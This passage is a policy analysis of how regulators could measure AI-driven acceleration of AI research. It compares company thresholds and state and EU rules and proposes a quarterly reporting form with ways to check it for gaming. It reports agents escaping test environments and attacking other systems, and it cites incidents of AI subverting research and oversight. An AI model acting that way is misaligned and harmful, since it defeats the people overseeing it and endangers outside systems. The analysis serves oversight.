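Most of the change in Anthropic's position comes from the word "expect." A company that waits for test scores to confirm a doubling will find out after it has done the research that caused it. A company that uses a forecast can start protections earlier, but outsiders need to know what the forecast contains. Anthropic hasn't told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but lists them among the evidence it couldn't describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

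Forecasts also make the decision less dependent on the exact slope of past scores. Toby Ord finds that after allowing for a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, scores have been rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If Ord is right, the scores don't show that a doubling has happened. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Neither argument rules out a doubling in the next few models.

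The baseline matters as much as the forecast. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy uses two other baselines, one of which is the fastest progress over at least three generations without much help from AI. A company that averaged 15 points a year on a capability index, but 18 during its best three generations, would need 30 points a year to double its average and 36 to double its best stretch. The fastest of several short periods usually benefits from some luck or measurement error, so this comparison tends to set a high bar.

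The policy's other comparison is with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That rate can be understood in two ways. If the company gets it by projecting its old trend forward, METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration just meets the condition.

Anthropic may instead estimate how fast it would be improving today if its staff worked without AI. If that pace is 1.2 times the old one, as METR's estimates imply, then an actual pace of twice the old one is only about 1.7 times the pace without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, the overall acceleration would have to reach a factor of about 2.7 to meet the condition, which is still within METR's range.

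Anthropic's policy has a separate test of whether AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the difference in pace, which suggests that the baseline is the old trend. If the baseline were the pace Anthropic would have without AI, the whole difference would be due to AI by definition, and the test would be unnecessary. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its determination, so outsiders can't tell which baseline it used.

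The policy also sets no minimum duration for a doubling. Its three-generation requirement applies to the earlier period, not the doubling. The Opus 5.5 finding's word "sustained" is therefore stricter than the policy's text, although the policy does require that a continuing trend seem likely to bring more acceleration.

The condition on causes is much easier to satisfy, because AI's role only has to be plausible. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. METR thinks AI probably causes most of the current acceleration, which is more than the condition requires.

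The policy also covers "aggregate capabilities", so a doubling on METR's well-specified tasks might not be enough to meet it.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't, as Zinner reports. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private report. This is so close to the threshold of 2, relative to the width of METR's range, that no test of Anthropic's progress could have shown whether the company had crossed it.

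### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. The High level is based on researcher uplift, and a model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI considers this level reached if an AI agent is better than human research scientists, or if the company achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

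Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies when people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. The automation level applies when a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | What follows |
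|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Double the rate of progress in capabilities, observed or expected | Progress without much help from AI | Planned security, logging and testing measures, with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Help that each researcher gets from AI | The same researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (by development time) | Time per generation, cut to a fifth for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
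| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A substantial speed-up of AI progress | Historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before large internal deployments |

A developer could therefore pass one company's threshold and be far from another's. Doubling its pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires each generation to take a fifth of the time it used to. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold speedup would need a researcher uplift of about 34, compared with about 5 for a doubling. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", which leaves more to the company's judgement. An official who heard that two companies were both "below the threshold" would learn very little about which was accelerating faster.

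### State laws and the European code

GovAI describes these company policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws generally require developers to have a framework for dangerous capabilities and to explain how they apply it, but let them choose most of the measurements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

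SB 53 covers internal use, but does not require a developer to report what share of its research is automated, or how much uplift or acceleration it gets from AI. A company could go from using AI as an assistant to having it lead most research tasks, conclude that the risk of catastrophe was still low, and report that conclusion without any of these figures. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and very large financial losses, so faster research is not a catastrophic risk by itself.

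A company can break its voluntary policy without breaking the law. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not a legal one. The company handles the requirements of laws that define the term, such as SB 53, in a separate compliance framework. An official would have to check which document contains a particular promise to find out whether the state could enforce it.

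New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Pistillo and colleagues list it and California's law as requiring frameworks, transparency reports and safety protocols. They suggest using these documents for information about how far a company has automated its research. Companies now disclose this information only voluntarily, each using its own measures.

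The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider, but it doesn't specify how to measure the share of research that AI does or how much faster research has become.

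Pistillo and colleagues see a wider problem with reports on individual models, which developers write when they release a model to the public. These reports don't describe how a company organises its research or how much of it AI agents do. A company could also use several stronger models internally between two releases, as Anthropic did in the months that METR examined. Even excellent reports on the released models would miss most of what happened in between.

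Anthropic made its determination public in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Companies selling shares to the public must warn buyers about important risks, so the planned sale gave Anthropic a reason to keep its statements about the threshold up to date. But these warnings are meant for investors rather than safety officials, and a developer that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have this reason to update its statements.

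### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and it can't be enforced in court. An auditor might choose to examine how much research a company has automated, but the published outline doesn't include a measure of automation.

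Several bills would go further, but none is law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require developers to have safety frameworks and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Pistillo and colleagues cite it among measures to establish independent verification organisations, which would check developers' claims. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An August 2026 bill from Representative Whitesides addresses monitoring of self-improving systems.

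Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a programme in the Department of Energy would test advanced AI and use the results to recommend plans for containing it. These plans might be out of date if the people writing them didn't know how much of a company's research was already run by AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues similarly point out that an official who can issue an emergency order to stop a dangerous project must first find out that it exists. The people running the project may themselves be relying on AI agents to tell them about it.

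## What data a regulator could require

Researchers and the state of California have proposed several lists of figures that AI developers should report about their use of AI in research. Most of these figures would show how much of the work AI does, while fewer would show how much this speeds up progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, concludes that people understand the acceleration less well than the automation.

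### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues published the longest list in March 2026. They group 14 metrics by how a company would collect them.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | Scores on research tasks; the same scores compared with people and with people helped by AI; tests of oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; the fall in computing power needed for a fixed level of performance |
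| Staff surveys | Views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | Researchers' use of time; defects in work that AI produced; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of computing power among uses; capital share of research spending; list of actions that AI may take |

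The *capital share* is the percentage of a company's research spending that goes to computing power. It should rise as companies pay for AI agents in place of people. If a company spends $100 million on computing power and $50 million on staff, its capital share is 67%. Spending another $50 million on computing power raises it to 75%, whether the money goes to agents or to a bigger training run. If chip prices halved instead, the share would fall to 50% even if the research stayed the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power. The share is easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

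The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a broader version, which would measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including chip factories.

A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. The software would separate research tasks, such as designing experiments, from directing AI and reviewing its output. If coding fell from 20 hours a week to 4 while reviewing AI's work rose from 2 hours to 12, an official would learn that review is becoming the bottleneck, which the share of work that is automated doesn't show. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may dislike being watched. Hours can also shift because managers change their priorities.

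The number of researchers a company employs is hard to interpret. A company that automates research might need fewer people, but until AI can do everything, it can also make each person more valuable, so the company might hire more. A growing research staff is therefore poor evidence that a company has automated little.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. By Amdahl's law, automating the last human task could also speed up progress greatly while barely changing the metrics.

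### Before an intelligence explosion and at its start

In their September 2026 paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues ask for data that would help officials judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, notice when one starts, and judge the risk of people losing control of AI. The data for this last purpose concern oversight, and include reports of incidents and of how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so standardised reporting has some support inside the companies that would have to do it.

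To notice the start of self-improvement, officials would need to know the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency. Companies already collect much of this data. To judge how likely self-improvement is, officials would need less familiar data on whether computing power, training data, slow processes or tasks that AI can't do are holding back progress. For example, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagreed because nobody knows whether useful experiments must keep growing with the largest models. A record of the size of each company's experiments would help settle this.

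Chan, Winter and colleagues also want companies to break down their research spending into people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research work. They take these categories from Cunningham and colleagues, who had no figures for AI's share of research spending when they estimated the strength of the feedback loop.

Leaving out AI's share can greatly change an estimate of the returns parameter, *r*. Suppose a company's software efficiency triples in a year. Its research staff grows by 25%, its computing power for experiments doubles, and its computing power for research agents grows eightfold. If these inputs account for a third, a half and a sixth of spending, research input has grown about 2.2-fold and *r* is about 1.4. An analyst who didn't know about the agents would calculate that input had grown 1.7-fold and that *r* was 2.2. Even 1.4 is probably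 too high, because a stronger agent gets more research done with each hour of chip time.

### What agents may do without asking

Pistillo and colleagues think that measures of how much work AI does, such as the share of code it writes, are saturated or soon will be. They would rather know what AI agents can decide for themselves. They want companies to report an automation level for each type of task and how much computing power agents can use for experiments without a person's approval.

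An agent that can only make code run faster poses less risk than one that can also launch training runs and choose how to test the next model. Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2026 RAND paper that treats autonomy as one of several factors in how much oversight a research agent needs. They consider the danger greatest when agents have a lot of both autonomy and access. They would also add up the resources of agents that can work together. If a company gives 1,000 agents 10 chip-hours each, and the agents can pool their work, their real limit is 10,000 chip-hours.

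They also ask for a list of decisions that companies will reserve for people, and a description of every case in which AI made one anyway. The list might include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but hasn't said which ones.

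A signature doesn't show that a person made the decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would add a short survey to the approval process. The people approving a training run, for example, would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. People might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, but they would be answering about one recent decision rather than their work in general. A regulator could also require tests of how well human reviewers and monitoring software catch faults in agents' work.

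### California's recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations in September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency completed its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November.

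CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the agency wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The agency also wants them to report automation levels, and it recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Independent auditors would need a state licence, which they could lose if they lacked independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the auditors would give regulators unredacted findings.

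The most ambitious proposal is to let the state limit recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI designing its own successor without human input. CalMatters writes more broadly of limits on using AI to design AI. Anthropic found no part of its research that was fully autonomous in August, so a cap based on the narrow definition might not affect the company, while the broad one would cover work that every leading developer does every day.

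A cap on computing power for research agents would be easier to define, and the proposed disclosure would supply the figures. But a fixed cap would become looser over time. If developers learned to run the same agents with a third of the computing power, the cap would allow three times as much work. The state would have to keep lowering the cap or define it by what agents can do.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, may be the one to decide whether to sign them. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown mechanism.

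### A specimen quarterly return

A regulator could combine these proposals into one form that each large developer files every quarter. The nine-item version below leaves out lines of code and staff estimates of uplift, which are easy to collect but are poor measures of the pace of research.

| Item | Definition | Unit | Unknown it would help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research inputs | Staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for research agents | Dollars, full-time staff and chip-hours | Returns to research, and how far agents replace people |
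| 2. Large experiments | Experiments that used at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run so far | Number and chip-hours | Whether a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration |
| 3. Model record | Scores on a fixed set of tests for every model used in research, with the dates when its training began and ended and when most researchers got access | Index points and dates | Pace of progress and length of each cycle |
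| 4. Efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score, separately for training and for running a model | Ratio to a year earlier | Pace of software progress, and how many agents the same chips can run |
| 5. Gain from the newest model | Results of the last two models on the same research tasks, with equal chips, time and human help | Ratio of results | Whether each cycle gains more than the last |
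| 6. Automation levels | Level of each type of task, with every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks | AL0 to AL5, and number of lines | How much research AI does, and where |
| 7. Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, including directing and checking AI | Percentage of hours | Which human tasks limit the pace |
| 8. Agents' free computing power | The most that one agent, or a group able to coordinate, can spend without approval, and the total spent this way | Chip-hours | How much agents could do before a person stepped in |
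| 9. Reserved decisions | Decisions that only people may make, and every case in which AI made one | List and number of cases | Whether people still control research and releases |

Items 1 and 4 would give analysts most of what they need to estimate *r*. Item 1 includes both dollars and physical quantities so that analysts can separate a change in purchases from a change in prices. They would have to estimate AI-attributable acceleration from several items because none measures it directly, and they could still disagree about how much of a speed-up came from better data or an idea that someone had without AI.

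Companies could distort every item, though some distortions are easier to find than others.

| Item | How a company could game it | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research inputs | Record research agents as a product cost | Compare the total with chip purchases and cloud invoices |
| 2. Large experiments | Split a large experiment into several small ones | Look for linked runs in a sample of job logs |
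| 3. Model record | Omit a model by calling it a test version | Search access logs for models that researchers used |
| 4. Efficiency | Pick tests that suit its newest methods | Choose the tests, and keep some of them secret |
| 5. Gain from the newest model | Give the newer model more attempts or better tools | Have an outside evaluator run the comparison |
| 6. Automation levels | Add a token human approval to lower the level | Regrade a random sample and compare it with item 7 |
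| 7. Researchers' time | Label time spent on other work as checking AI | Interview researchers about a few recent days |
| 8. Agents' free computing power | Give many agents small separate allowances | Add up spending by agents that share files or messages |
| 9. Reserved decisions | Have people sign without reading | Record how long approvals take and how often people refuse |

An inspector can check the figures for computing power because they must add up. A company with 100,000 chips has about 218 million chip-hours available in a 91-day quarter. If it reports 150 million hours of use and 30 million idle hours, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 38 million. This check would find missing hours, but to find mislabelled ones the inspector would have to examine some of the jobs run on the chips.

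A regulator could also check some items against each other. If a company grades its data analysis at AL3, where people still make the decisions, but item 7 shows that researchers spend almost no time on analysis, the grade is probably too low. The company could falsify both figures, but it would have to keep them consistent every quarter.

Item 5 is the form's most direct test of self-improvement, but also its least proven. Its result will depend on the tasks used, and a model that does twice as well on small tasks may improve a large training run by much less. A regulator should expect several quarters of noisy results before drawing conclusions.

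A quarterly form would also be too slow for some changes. If companies file a month after each quarter ends, the regulator might not learn about a change early in the quarter until almost four months later. The value of the agents that OpenAI's staff use has been doubling roughly every month. If that continued, it would increase nearly sixteenfold in that time. Companies could also notify the regulator within a few days of giving most researchers a stronger model, raising the limit in item 8 or discovering a breach of item 9.

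### Public or confidential

Published figures are easier to correct because outside researchers can recalculate them and employees can notice false ones. California's agency would help employees report such problems by extending its whistleblower protections to contractors and former staff. But a company that must publish everything has more reason to keep its records vague.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments for several of the most useful metrics. They rate the capital share as moderately sensitive and the division of computing power as highly sensitive, because the latter reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest that these reports might give totals for the whole industry.

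Such totals would protect secrets poorly if a government published them, because there are so few leading developers. If three developers used 60 million chip-hours on research agents, one that used 25 million could work out that the other two used 35 million between them. Averages can also hide the developer an official most needs to see. If two developers are progressing at their old pace and a third at 2.5 times its old pace, the average is 1.5 times the old pace.

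A better compromise would be to send the whole form to the regulator and publish a short version. The public version could include the automation levels, the list of reserved decisions, and the regulator's own estimate of the company's acceleration, calculated from the model record and given with its range and baseline. None of these describes a training method. The regulator could publish scores for unreleased models a year later, when competitors would learn little from them.

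### Common definitions and revisions

Without common definitions, two honest companies can report very different figures for the same work. Suppose each uses 10 million chip-hours on AI agents, including 4 million on agents that check other agents' work. If one company counts the checking as research and the other as security, the first will report 10 million chip-hours of research and the second will report 6 million.

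Dates, dollars and chip-hours are the easiest data to define the same way for every company. Research tasks are harder because companies organise their work differently. A regulator could let each company keep its own task categories if it showed how they matched a standard list. Companies would still need to grade the tasks by the same rules.

Any fixed reporting form will go out of date. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect the metrics to need updating as people learn which effects of automation matter most. Pistillo and colleagues want a task force at the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a first standard quickly and improve it later. A law could require companies to report and leave the Center to define the metrics in detail.

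When a figure triggers a duty, changing its definition also changes which companies have to comply, so companies would have good reason to lobby over apparently technical details. The regulator could limit revisions to once a year and have companies report figures under both the old and new definitions for the first four quarters. If companies also had to keep the underlying records, the regulator could recalculate earlier figures when a definition changed.

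### Self-reporting or inspectors

Companies have reasons to misreport how much of their research is automated. A developer might understate the figure for fear of government intervention, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention, and one that is selling shares might exaggerate it. Self-reporting is cheap and would cover every quarter, but officials shouldn't rely on it alone for figures that trigger costly duties.

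Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's supervision of banks. Inspectors who stay at a company can learn how it keeps its records and notice when something is missing.

Voluntary access is less dependable than a legal right to see the records. METR's assessment of Anthropic was going to include a check of how much computing power the company gives to safety work, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that this check was dropped midway. A legal right wouldn't remove every dispute about scope, but the company could no longer end one by refusing access.

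Auditors also depend on the companies for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. California's agency suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that a company can't reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

Even resident inspectors would see only a small part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues describe a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Inspectors would have to read samples and use AI to search the rest. They should choose that AI themselves, because the company's own model might miss the same things as the agents it was checking.

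### Cost, trade secrets and targets

Most of the form would add little to a leading developer's costs. The developer already has accounts, staff records and detailed plans for its chips, and it must already decide what any agents with access to its systems may do. Tracking researchers' time and comparing successive models would take more work. An average run of Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement, cost $282. At that price, testing two models six times on each of the test's eight tasks would cost about $27,000. Larger and more realistic tasks would cost much more, so a regulator might require them only for a company's strongest models.

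Small companies shouldn't have to file the whole form. Chan, Winter and colleagues think reporting and auditing rules make the most sense for developers whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some meaningful threshold. A threshold based on revenue or released products would miss a company that kept a very capable model for its own research.

Collecting no data has risks too. IFP warns that a political backlash against disruption from AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Officials who know which companies are speeding up, and by how much, can aim their rules at those companies.

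The objection about trade secrets is strongest for detailed descriptions of experiments, because a rival could learn a lot from a list of methods that a company had tried and abandoned. The form avoids this risk by collecting quantities instead, but these can also reveal a company's strategy, and a government database of them would attract spies. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive records at the company and take away only their findings.

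Companies will also try to improve whatever figure a regulator watches. If strict duties began when AI led half of all research tasks, a company could stay below that threshold by adding a minor human step to enough tasks. The extra step might do nothing for safety, and the regulator would lose a useful measurement. Tying the duties to several measures makes this harder, because a company hiding an acceleration would have to adjust its automation levels, chip records and model scores together.

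A regulator could start an inspection when any two of these items change sharply, and use the findings to decide whether stricter duties apply. This would be better than acting only when every item passes a limit, because a company could escape that rule by manipulating just one. Companies would also have less reason to distort a figure if a high value led first to an inspection rather than to an automatic penalty.
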